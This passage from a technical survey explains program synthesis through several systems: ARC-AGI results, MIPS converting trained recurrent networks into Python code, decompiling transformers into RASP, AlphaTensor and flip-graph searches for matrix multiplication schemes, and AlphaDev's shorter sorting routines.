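Other results show that high scores don't require an explicit program. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that didn't prompt for one. However, ARC Prize observed that the model described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand, a kind of domain-specific language, to track the game's state and plan its actions. This is close to induction, but the benchmark scores only the actions, so a wrong rule that happens to work scores as well as a correct one.

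An ARC score on its own also can't show how well a system induces programs. ARC Prize reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million parameters that repeatedly improves its predicted answer, solves about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. On at least six of the test grids in Land's public run, only models that saw pictures got the right answer. Comparisons that change only the method are more informative, and they favour combining induction with transduction. When another team added Li and colleagues' two models, including the one that writes programs, to its own transductive system, its score on the 400 public puzzles rose from 47.1% to 61.9%.

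An agent can also store and reuse programs, an advantage that ARC scores don't measure. Zeng and colleagues ran Schema for 36 hours in MazeBench, a maze world of 256 rooms. After about 20,000 actions, its program had 2,012 lines, while a version that kept notes in prose had 6,133 lines of notes. Early on, the agent learned that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and every step went as predicted.

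According to ARC Prize, the games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals. This suits induction well, because a program that predicts every screen exactly must exist. If the games involved chance, even the best possible program would sometimes predict wrongly, so a single failed prediction would no longer show that the program needed correcting.

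## MIPS: training a neural network on examples and turning it into code

Schema's language model writes its program as text, but researchers can also get a program without writing or enumerating candidate code. They train a neural network to turn the example inputs into the outputs, then examine its weights to work out what algorithm it learned.

A network's weights are easier to improve than code. Changing one symbol of a program can change every output, so it is hard to tell which symbol to fix in a nearly correct program. A network's output changes smoothly with its weights. A method called gradient descent can therefore calculate, for all the weights at once, whether slightly increasing or decreasing each one would reduce the error, adjust them accordingly, and repeat this thousands of times. But nobody can read the resulting list of numbers, and the network may be right only on inputs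 like those in its training data.

### Learning from short inputs, testing on long ones

An algorithm for addition works on numbers of any length. To check whether a network has learned such an algorithm, researchers train it on short inputs and test it on longer ones. Success on the longer inputs is called length generalisation.

In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave a network a separate memory with numbered locations, like a computer's. A computer reads one location at a time, but gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice, so the Neural Turing Machine reads a weighted average of the values in all the locations. If three locations hold 3, 7 and 5 and have weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it reads 6.4. Training can then shift the weight gradually toward the right location.

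Graves and colleagues trained the Neural Turing Machine to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors. It could then copy much longer ones, although in a sequence of 120 it repeated one vector, which shifted all the later ones back by one place. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network that reads its input one element at a time and carries a fixed number of values from step to step, got rapidly worse beyond length 20. From the memory locations the Neural Turing Machine used, the researchers inferred that it wrote each vector to the next location, went back to the start and read them in order. They wrote this algorithm down by hand as pseudocode.

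Kaiser and Sutskever (*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, 2015) designed a network for harder tasks such as multiplying long numbers. The Neural GPU spreads its input over a grid of cells and repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours, using the same learned rule throughout. The number of rounds of updates equals the length of the input, so the total computation grows with the square of the length, as it does in long multiplication. They trained the network on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. The table shows how often every bit of a sum was correct.

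| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Recurrent network with a stack | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU also multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without an error, while the LSTM couldn't learn to multiply even 20-bit numbers. But each result came from 729 training runs with different settings and random starting weights, and usually only a few of them produced a Neural GPU that still worked at 2,000 bits.

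Even the successful networks had not quite learned arithmetic. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) examined networks that gave the right answer for more than 99% of random numbers much longer than those in training. These networks often failed on sums that carry a digit across many places. One that could multiply 2 by 2 failed when both numbers had many leading zeros.

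Random tests rarely reveal the carrying problem, because a carry across k binary places occurs with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for 20 places. Chan and Cotterell's error bound has the same limitation.

Later changes made training more dependable. Price and colleagues found that networks learned decimal multiplication more reliably if they first practised in base 2 and then in base 4. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, reduced the training needed for binary multiplication from 30,000 steps to 800. All their trained networks had error rates below 1% on inputs 100 times as long as those in training, but a rate just below 1% could still include many failures on long carries.

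### How MIPS turns weights into code

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated what Graves and colleagues had done by hand. Their system, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a network and converts it into a Python program. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs.

MIPS uses a recurrent network of the form

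hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is the i-th output and hᵢ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network carries forward. The functions f and g are themselves small networks. They are the same at every position, so a program needs only a formula for f, a formula for g and a loop.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It chooses from about 75 million combinations of width and depth, ordered by simplicity. It tries larger and larger networks, with five sets of random starting weights for each size, until one gets every test case right. It then searches the smaller sizes for the simplest one that still works. The task often explains the resulting size. For example, when the task was to return the number from k steps earlier, the smallest network had k + 1 numbers in its hidden state, enough to store the current number and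 the k before it.

Next, MIPS simplifies the weights, because many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, doubling the numbers in the hidden state and halving the weights that read them leaves the outputs unchanged. MIPS converts the network to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this step, its program for adding the last five numbers used five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483 and mixed them at every step. After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

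MIPS then runs the network on the training examples and collects the hidden states. When the inputs are bits or integers, the states often form tight clusters, and MIPS treats each cluster as a single state. If there are 2ᵇ clusters, they may represent b bits. If the clusters lie on a regular grid, or lattice, they may represent integers, even if some grid points have no cluster. For example, the hidden state might be a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite the values as 0.2 + 1.5k, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5.

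Once the states have such labels, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS looks for a short formula that reproduces each table. For bits, it compares several logical and arithmetic expressions and keeps the shortest. For integers, it tries a linear formula and, if that fails, every formula of up to six symbols. MIPS still searches, but only for short formulas, because training has already broken the program into parts.

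### Binary addition

For binary addition, the network receives one bit of each number at a time, starting with the lowest. Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 hidden states and found four clusters. The hidden state must record whether to carry a 1, and because g computes the output from the hidden state alone, it must also contain the output bit. These two bits have four possible combinations, one for each cluster.

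The clusters start out unlabeled, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning pairs of bits to them and chooses the one that gives the shortest program. The table shows the new state for each current state and pair of input bits. Each state is written as a pair, with the output bit first and the carry bit second.

| Current state | Inputs 0 and 0 | Inputs 0 and 1, in either order | Inputs 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
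| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The top two rows have the same entries, and so do the bottom two, so the old output bit has no effect. The new state depends only on the sum of the old carry and the two input bits. The new output is 1 if this sum is odd, and the new carry is 1 if it is greater than 1. With clearer variable names, the program that MIPS generated is:

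```
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
        x = s[i]; y = t[i]
        out = carry ^ x ^ y
        carry = carry + x + y > 1
        result.append(out)
    return result
```

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads 3 as 1, 1, 0 and reads 1 as 1, 0, 0, with the lowest bit first. The sums at the three positions, including carries, are 2, 2 and 1, so it outputs 0, 0, 1, which is 4.

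This is the ripple-carry adder, a standard method in computer hardware. The loop runs ten times because the training lists had ten bits, but replacing 10 with the length of the lists makes it work for any length. Every step applies the same two formulas, so a carry can pass through any number of places. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs, to verify that the method adds any two binary numbers correctly. They did part of this work by hand and hope that future systems will automate it.

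The adder is a modest discovery, though, because people already knew it and the task was an easy version of addition. The bits of the two numbers arrive in matching pairs, which Kaiser and Sutskever point out makes addition much easier. A finite automaton can then check the sum, and a variant of an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 can learn such automata without a neural network. The Neural GPU solved the harder version, in which one whole number comes after the other.

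### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. A task counted as solved if the Python program was right in every test case.

| | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo | Not solved by GPT-4 Turbo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by MIPS | 19 | 13 | 32 |
| Not solved by MIPS | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 32 | 62 |

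The benchmark favoured MIPS because Michaud and colleagues started with tasks that a recurrent network should be able to do and removed every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. The 32 successes out of 62 therefore measure how often MIPS can extract a program from a network that already works, not how often it would succeed on a new problem, where training might also fail. The researchers excluded those tasks because they were studying the extraction of algorithms rather than whether networks can learn them. They also state that the benchmark can't show that MIPS is better than a language model, only that it can solve some tasks on which a language model fails.

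MIPS also had far more information than GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo saw a list of ten elements with the corresponding outputs and had three attempts at each task. MIPS trained its networks for at least 10,000 steps with 4,096 examples per step. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's failures look like bad luck. For instance, it solved the tasks of summing the last four, five, six and seven numbers, but not the last two or three. More attempts, or a current model, would probably have reduced the number of tasks that only MIPS solved.

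Many of the tasks were also similar. Of the 32 that MIPS solved, 13 only required returning a recent element or adding up the last few. It solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, although only the number at which a digit carries changes. It could keep a running total modulo 3, but not modulo 4 to 8. The networks had learned all of these tasks perfectly, so the failures came from the extraction.

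### When the hidden states form no lattice

Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons for failure. In some networks, the hidden states are close to a lattice but too noisy or distorted for MIPS to label all of them correctly, so a few entries in the lookup table are wrong. A person might see the pattern and ignore the errors, but MIPS looks for a formula that fits exactly and finds none. This happened when the task was to subtract the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current number.

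Other networks have no lattice to find because they store continuous quantities. Suppose a network stored the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, with each gap half as large as the one before. A spacing of 0.25 would fit these four values, but the next count would require 0.125, and the one after that 0.0625. The network could still compare two counts, but MIPS would find no fixed spacing. MIPS failed on the tasks of finding the most frequent number in a list because the networks used continuous values.

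Larger problems would cause further difficulties. The number of ways to label clusters with bits rises from 24 for four clusters and two bits to 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, for 16 clusters and four bits. The search for integer formulas stops at six symbols. A recurrent network also does a fixed amount of work per input element, so it can't carry out algorithms such as long multiplication, whose running time grows faster than the input.

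MIPS learns from test cases, without any human code. Michaud and colleagues argue that it could therefore discover entirely new algorithms, whereas a language model has learned from programs that people wrote. The adder shows that MIPS can find an algorithm without having seen it. But people chose tasks they knew how to solve, so the experiment doesn't test whether MIPS can find an algorithm that nobody knows. There is better support for the other claimed benefit, that people can read and verify the result, because the researchers did both with the adder.

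### Extracting programs from transformers

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to pass information directly between positions in a text. Their internal values are hard to separate because a transformer often stores several features in overlapping combinations of the same numbers, which is called superposition. Two research groups published ways to work around this problem in 2026.

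In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) changed the network to a Discrete Transformer, which stores each variable as a separate number. Attention can only copy a value from one position, and each arithmetic module normally takes two variables. As in the Neural Turing Machine, the network starts with weighted averages so that gradient descent can work, but training gradually replaces these with definite choices. The researchers then test whether each attention unit follows a simple rule, such as "copy the previous element", and search for a formula for each arithmetic module. For the exclusive or of the last two bits, the formula simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is exact for bits.

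On 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, MIPS had solved 21 perfectly and the Discrete Transformer solved 20. Only MIPS solved binary addition; the Discrete Transformer's program was 99% accurate, so it had not captured the exact rule. The Discrete Transformer also closely reproduced five continuous processes that MIPS can't represent, such as a moving average and a damped oscillation. But Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes. For tasks that combine information from many positions, the Discrete Transformer may also need more layers as inputs get longer.

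Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small, ordinary transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. After slightly simplifying a network, the researchers can translate all of it into a RASP program, but the program is enormous, so they remove every part that has little effect on the output. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this pruning reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The short program calculates how often each character occurs and picks the largest value. MIPS had failed on similar tasks because it needs whole numbers, whereas these programs can use fractions.

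The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs.

| Type of task | Length generalisation | Tasks | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms, such as sorting | No | 3 | 0 |
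| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

This supports the idea that networks succeed on longer inputs when they have learned a short program. Failed extraction is weaker evidence that no such program exists, because the method also failed for five languages on which the networks generalised. The Neural GPU's trouble with long carries shows that a 90% match on random inputs is far from a proof.

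Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but parts of it might. Their program for copying a string that has no repeated symbols finds where the current symbol occurred earlier and outputs the symbol that came next. Other researchers have found the same mechanism, called an induction head, in full-sized language models.

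### A network that learns its own programming language

MIPS extracts code from a network after training. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to write and run programs in a language it develops during training. The network, called the Neural Language Interpreter, has a vocabulary of tokens that start with no meaning. One part reads the examples and writes a sequence of tokens, and another part executes them one at a time. The two parts learn together from input-output examples alone, so nobody has to design a domain-specific language.

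The first guess at a program is often wrong on unfamiliar tasks. The system then uses gradient descent to adjust the program to fit the examples better, keeping the interpreter's weights fixed. To make this possible, it treats each token as an adjustable blend of the whole vocabulary. The table shows accuracy on tasks unlike those in training.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | First guess | With gradient search | Best other method |
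|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift a sequence by 1 to 5 places | Shift by 6 to 10 places | 0% | 99% | 3% |
| Shift by 7 to 9 places | Shift by 1 to 3 places | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Single operations | Combined operations | 17% | 91% | 29% |

The learned programs help explain the first row. Token 231 shifted a sequence by one place and token 476 by two. For a shift of eight places, longer than any in training, the search found a program with four copies of token 231 and two of token 476. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed either the separate tokens or the step-by-step execution, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

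These tests measure a different ability from the Neural GPU's tests, because the sequences always had 20 elements and only the length of the required program increased. On a harder benchmark based on DeepCoder's list operations, the system was competitive with methods that had seen the correct programs during training. However, its language is very limited. A token can't take an argument, so "add k" would need a separate token or combination of tokens for each k, and programs can't choose between branches. The meaning of a token is also stored in the interpreter's weights, so researchers can observe that token 231 shifts the sequences they try, but unlike Michaud and colleagues with their adder, they can't prove that it always will.

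## AlphaTensor and AlphaDev: faster algorithms for functions already known

Macfarlane and colleagues' network must infer each function from examples. In setting B, a correct program already exists, and the aim is to find a faster one. The best-studied case is matrix multiplication, a basic step in neural networks and scientific software.

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The standard way to multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B is to compute each entry of the result C as the sum of two products. For example, c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, where a₁₂ is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of A. This takes eight multiplications and four additions for the whole matrix.

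### Strassen's seven products

In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that needs only seven multiplications. The table shows this method applied to a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
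| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |
| c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ | 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19 |
| c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ | −2 + 24 = 22 |
| c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ | 35 + 8 = 43 |
| c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ | 65 − 35 − 2 + 22 = 50 |

The method saves one multiplication but uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. This isn't worthwhile for single numbers, but it is when the entries are large matrices, which take far longer to multiply than to add. A 1,024×1,024 matrix, for instance, can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 512×512 blocks. The order of the factors matters when multiplying matrices, but Strassen's formulas still hold for blocks because every product has entries of A on the left and entries of B on the right.

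The same method can be applied to each of the seven block products, and repeated until the blocks are single numbers. For matrices of size N = 2ᵏ, this takes k rounds and 7ᵏ multiplications. Since 7 = 2^(log₂ 7), 7ᵏ equals N^(log₂ 7), or about N^2.807, whereas the standard method needs 8ᵏ = N³. For N = 1,024, Strassen's method takes 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. The additions don't raise the exponent. Each round has seven times as many blocks to add, but each block has a quarter as many entries, so the number of additions grows by a factor of 7/4 per round. Because of this growth, the total is proportional to the number in the last round, which is proportional to 7ᵏ.

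In the same way, any method that multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications gives an exponent of logₙ R. Theorists have lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by other means, but those algorithms achieve it only for astronomically large matrices (Moosbauer and Poole, 2025, *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*).

### Multiplication as a table of numbers

To search for such methods by computer, researchers describe matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional table of numbers, or tensor. For 2×2 matrices, the table is 4×4×4, with one dimension each for the entries of A, B and C. It has a 1 wherever the product of an entry of A and an entry of B belongs in an entry of C, and a 0 elsewhere. The table therefore has eight ones and 56 zeros, whatever numbers the matrices contain.

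Each of Strassen's products also corresponds to a table of this size. For example, m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ enters c₂₁ with a plus sign and c₂₂ with a minus sign. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, three lists describe this: u = (0, 0, 1, 1) for A, v = (1, 0, 0, 0) for B and w = (0, 0, 1, −1) for C. Each entry of the table is the product of one number from each list. Mathematicians write the table as u ⊗ v ⊗ w and call it a rank-one tensor. The table for m₂ has four entries that aren't zero:

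| | In c₂₁ | In c₂₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₂₁b₁₁ | 1 | −1 |
| a₂₂b₁₁ | 1 | −1 |

Of the four entries, only the one for a₂₁b₁₁ in c₂₁ is correct. The tables for m₁, m₄ and m₆ cancel the other three, and all seven tables add up to exactly the matrix multiplication tensor.

The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. Finding a method with the fewest multiplications therefore means finding the rank. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) gives the rank for 2×2 matrices as 7, so no method of this kind can use six multiplications. For 3×3 matrices, it gives a range of 19 to 23.

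This description also makes it possible to prove that a method is correct. If its rank-one tensors add up to the right table, the method works for every pair of matrices. The check compares 64 entries for 2×2 matrices and 16³ = 4,096 for 4×4 matrices. It removes the doubt about untested inputs that usually remains in setting B.

### AlphaTensor's game

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a single-player game. Their system, AlphaTensor, came from the AI company DeepMind. The game starts with the matrix multiplication tensor. On each move, the player chooses three lists, u, v and w, and subtracts u ⊗ v ⊗ w from the current tensor. The game ends when every entry is zero. The subtracted tensors then add up to the original one, so the moves form a correct algorithm with one multiplication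 per move.

The player loses one point per move, so the algorithm with the fewest multiplications gets the best score. If the player reaches the move limit, it also loses points equal to an upper bound on the rank of the remaining tensor.

A good move can look bad at first. The standard algorithm removes a single 1 with each move and finishes in eight moves. Playing Strassen's m₂ first removes one 1 but creates three new non-zero entries, raising the total from eight to ten. A player who only tried to reduce that total with each move would never start with m₂.

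There are also far too many moves to try them all. For 4×4 matrices, each of the three lists has 16 numbers. Even if every number is 0 or 1, that gives 2⁴⁸ moves, about 280 trillion, compared with hundreds in chess or Go.

AlphaTensor therefore uses a neural network that reads the current tensor, proposes a sample of moves and estimates how many more moves the game will take. A tree search explores sequences of the proposed moves and uses the estimates to decide which to explore further. Training adjusts the network to predict the final scores and the moves the search preferred. DeepMind had used the same approach in AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. Because AlphaTensor needs only one excellent game, its search uses the average of the most optimistic quarter of the predicted outcomes.

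The researchers also gave the network practice problems with known solutions. Adding up rank-one parts is much easier than breaking a tensor into them, so they generated 5 million sets of random lists and computed the tensor for each. This resembles DreamCoder's invented tasks. The random tensors had different properties from the real ones, but training on both kinds worked much better than training on either alone.

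To add variety, AlphaTensor also played in about 100,000 coordinate systems. A solution in any of them converts back into an ordinary algorithm. One network handled all matrix sizes up to 5×5. Training took about a week on 64 of Google's TPU cores (processors designed for neural networks), while 1,600 other processes played the games.

### Forty-seven multiplications, but only modulo 2

Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4×4 matrices using 7² = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47, the first improvement in over 50 years, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

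Working modulo 2 makes the problem easier because unwanted entries disappear whenever they add up to an even number, not just when they add up to zero. On ordinary whole numbers, the method would show only whether each entry of the result was even or odd, so it is useful for matrices of bits but not for the matrices in a neural network. Applying it repeatedly to matrices of bits gives an exponent of log₄ 47, or about 2.778. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, it needs 229 million multiplications, 19% fewer than Strassen's method.

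For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor only matched the 49 multiplications. It did better on some rectangular matrices. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. This record doesn't help with very large matrices. Combining the method with its versions for the other two arrangements of the same dimensions gives a method for 100×100 matrices that uses 76³ multiplications, so its exponent is log₁₀₀(76³), or about 2.82, which is worse than Strassen's.

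In another experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added the measured running time to the score. AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply 8,192×8,192 matrices, divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks, on a particular chip. The resulting algorithms ran faster than Strassen's method applied twice, even though they used the same number of multiplications and more additions, because the compiler could combine their operations more efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on another, so this gain depends on the hardware, unlike the number of multiplications.

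From AlphaTensor's solutions for sizes 3 to 6, the researchers also recognised a general method for multiplying an n×n skew-symmetric matrix by a list of n numbers. A skew-symmetric matrix changes sign when its rows and columns trade places. They proved that the method works for every n with (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, which is 54 for n = 10. The previous method needed about n², nearly twice as many for large n.

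### Flip graphs

AlphaTensor also reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. The same month, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), two mathematicians in Linz, reduced it to 95 without using a neural network. Their paper, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵*, names the earlier method after the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors.

It relies on a small change to an algorithm called a flip. The standard algorithm computes a₁₁b₁₁ for c₁₁ and a₁₁b₁₂ for c₁₂. Both products have the factor a₁₁, so a flip can replace the first one with a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂). This puts an unwanted a₁₁b₁₂ into c₁₁, but the algorithm already computes that product and can subtract it. It still uses two multiplications and gives the same result. For any two rank-one tensors with a common factor u, the rule is

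u ⊗ v ⊗ w + u ⊗ v′ ⊗ w′ = u ⊗ (v + v′) ⊗ w + u ⊗ v′ ⊗ (w′ − w).

A flip doesn't change the number of multiplications, but after many flips, two products may have both factors in common, so the algorithm can compute that product just once. Merging two products this way is the simplest kind of reduction. In a flip graph, every point is a correct algorithm, and every connection is a flip or a reduction. For 2×2 matrices modulo 2, the standard algorithm is eight steps away from Strassen's.

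The search starts at a known algorithm and makes random flips until a reduction becomes possible. Every step preserves correctness, so the search never visits an incorrect algorithm. Kauers and Moosbauer work modulo 2 because there are fewer possible factors, which makes shared factors more likely. Their program can take 100 million steps within minutes. For 3×3 matrices, more than 95% of walks of up to 10 million steps reached 23 multiplications, matching a record from 1976, but none reached 22. For larger matrices, they keep a pool of 20,000 algorithms and start new walks from randomly chosen ones.

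The table shows the number of multiplications each approach needed.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Flip graphs, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 times 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 times 4×4 | Ordinary | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 4×4 times 4×5 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4×4 times 4×5 | Ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 times 5×5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 times 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
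| 5×5 times 5×5 | Ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

The record of 95 multiplications depended on AlphaTensor, because the walk started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication algorithm and improved on it within seconds. The search reached only 97 when it started from the standard algorithm. The results of 47 for 4×4 matrices and 60 for 4×4 times 4×5 are better evidence for flip graphs, because those searches started from the standard algorithm.

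To get results for ordinary numbers, Kauers and Moosbauer try to extend each algorithm from arithmetic modulo 2 to modulo 4, then modulo 8 and so on, by solving a set of linear equations at each step. If enough steps succeed, they can usually recover ordinary coefficients. They found more than 100,000 algorithms with 47 multiplications, but none could be extended even to modulo 4. A later system, AlphaEvolve, used a different method to reduce the number of multiplications from 49 to 48 for complex numbers (see the next section).

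Moosbauer and Poole improved the search by considering only symmetric algorithms. In Strassen's method, for example, one of the seven rank-one tensors is symmetric by itself, and any one of the other six determines the remaining five. Requiring this symmetry leaves far fewer candidates to search. The search found methods with 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices and 153 for 6×6 matrices, in any arithmetic. The previous records for ordinary numbers were 97 and 160. The 6×6 method nearly matches Strassen's exponent (log₆ 153 is about 2.8075 and log₂ 7 about 2.8074), and a 6×6 method with 152 multiplications would improve on that exponent.

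Fewer operations don't always make a program faster. Stapleton (2025), in *A 60-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, trained small networks to multiply matrices and rounded their weights to −1, 0 or 1, much as MIPS rounds weights to whole numbers. After further simplification, one network gave a method with 23 multiplications and 60 additions, one addition fewer than the previous record. The process took about 5.5 seconds on a laptop. Stapleton expects little practical benefit, because moving numbers in memory can take more time than the saved arithmetic. When the matrix entries are single numbers, the standard method also uses fewer operations in total, with 27 multiplications and 18 additions.

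### AlphaDev: sorting with fewer instructions

DeepMind next applied the approach to ordinary computer code. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) presented AlphaDev, which writes programs in assembly language. Each assembly instruction tells the processor to do one simple thing, such as copy a number or compare two.

In AlphaDev's game, each move adds an instruction to the program. The state is the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after the program runs on test inputs. The reward depends on how many outputs are correct and on either the length of the program or its measured running time. As in AlphaTensor, a neural network guides a tree search.

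AlphaDev looked for routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Programs that sort long lists often divide them into short pieces and call such routines many times. If a routine only compares and moves numbers, its behavior depends only on their order. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, so testing one example of each can prove that a three-number routine is correct.

The best human routines were sorting networks, which compare and swap numbers in a fixed sequence. To sort A, B and C, such a network first puts B and C in order, then A and C, then A and B. The last two steps make the first output the smallest of all three numbers. But B is never larger than C after the first step, so the smaller of A and B is already the smallest. AlphaDev's program therefore leaves out one instruction.

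| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Sort 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |

An exhaustive search then showed that no program using this instruction set can sort three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions. The search covered about 10³² programs and took more than three days, even after the researchers used rules to exclude many of them. Such a search isn't feasible for four or more numbers.

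AlphaDev also wrote routines for lists whose length can vary up to a maximum. These need branches, instructions that determine which part of the program runs next. The human benchmark for up to four numbers checks the length and calls a separate sorting network for each length. When there are more than two numbers, AlphaDev's version sorts the first three and then, if there is a fourth, puts it in its place with a simplified routine. AlphaDev's routines for up to three, four and five numbers took 4% to 6% less time than the benchmarks.

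AlphaDev achieved a larger speedup on a different task, decoding numbers in one of Google's data formats. Its program ran about three times as fast as the human-written version on single values. The researchers checked it on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common cases, so this test didn't prove that the program was correct.

### Five numbers and a quarter of a million

The researchers translated AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers into C++, and the maintainers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, accepted them into its standard C++ library. Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70% for lists of five numbers, but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. Sorting a long list also involves dividing it into pieces, which the faster routines don't speed up.

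Most of the 70% gain probably came from replacing the library's older code rather than from AlphaDev's discovery, and a good human-written sorting network might have achieved much of it. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gains both to the saved instruction and to the lack of branches in the new code, but human-written sorting networks already had no branches. For five numbers, the library used a version of AlphaDev's routine with 43 instructions, only three fewer than the human benchmark.

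### Was learning needed?

Mankowitz and colleagues also ran AlphaDev with its learning replaced by stochastic search, which changes instructions at random and tends to keep changes that improve the score. This search failed to find the best routine for sorting three, four or five numbers when it started from an empty program, but it matched AlphaDev on all three, with less computation, when it started from a good sorting network.

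Setting B always has a correct program to start from, so the second test is closer to the practical problem. It shows that just shortening these three routines didn't require a neural network.

For the routines with branches, AlphaDev found faster programs than stochastic search did, even when the stochastic search started from a good program. But only AlphaDev was optimising for speed. Measuring the speed of every changed program would have taken too long, so the stochastic search minimised length, a poor guide to speed when a program has branches. AlphaDev's network learned to predict running time, so the system had to measure fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. The experiment therefore supports using learning to estimate a score that is slow to measure, but it doesn't show that stochastic search would have done worse with an equally good estimate.

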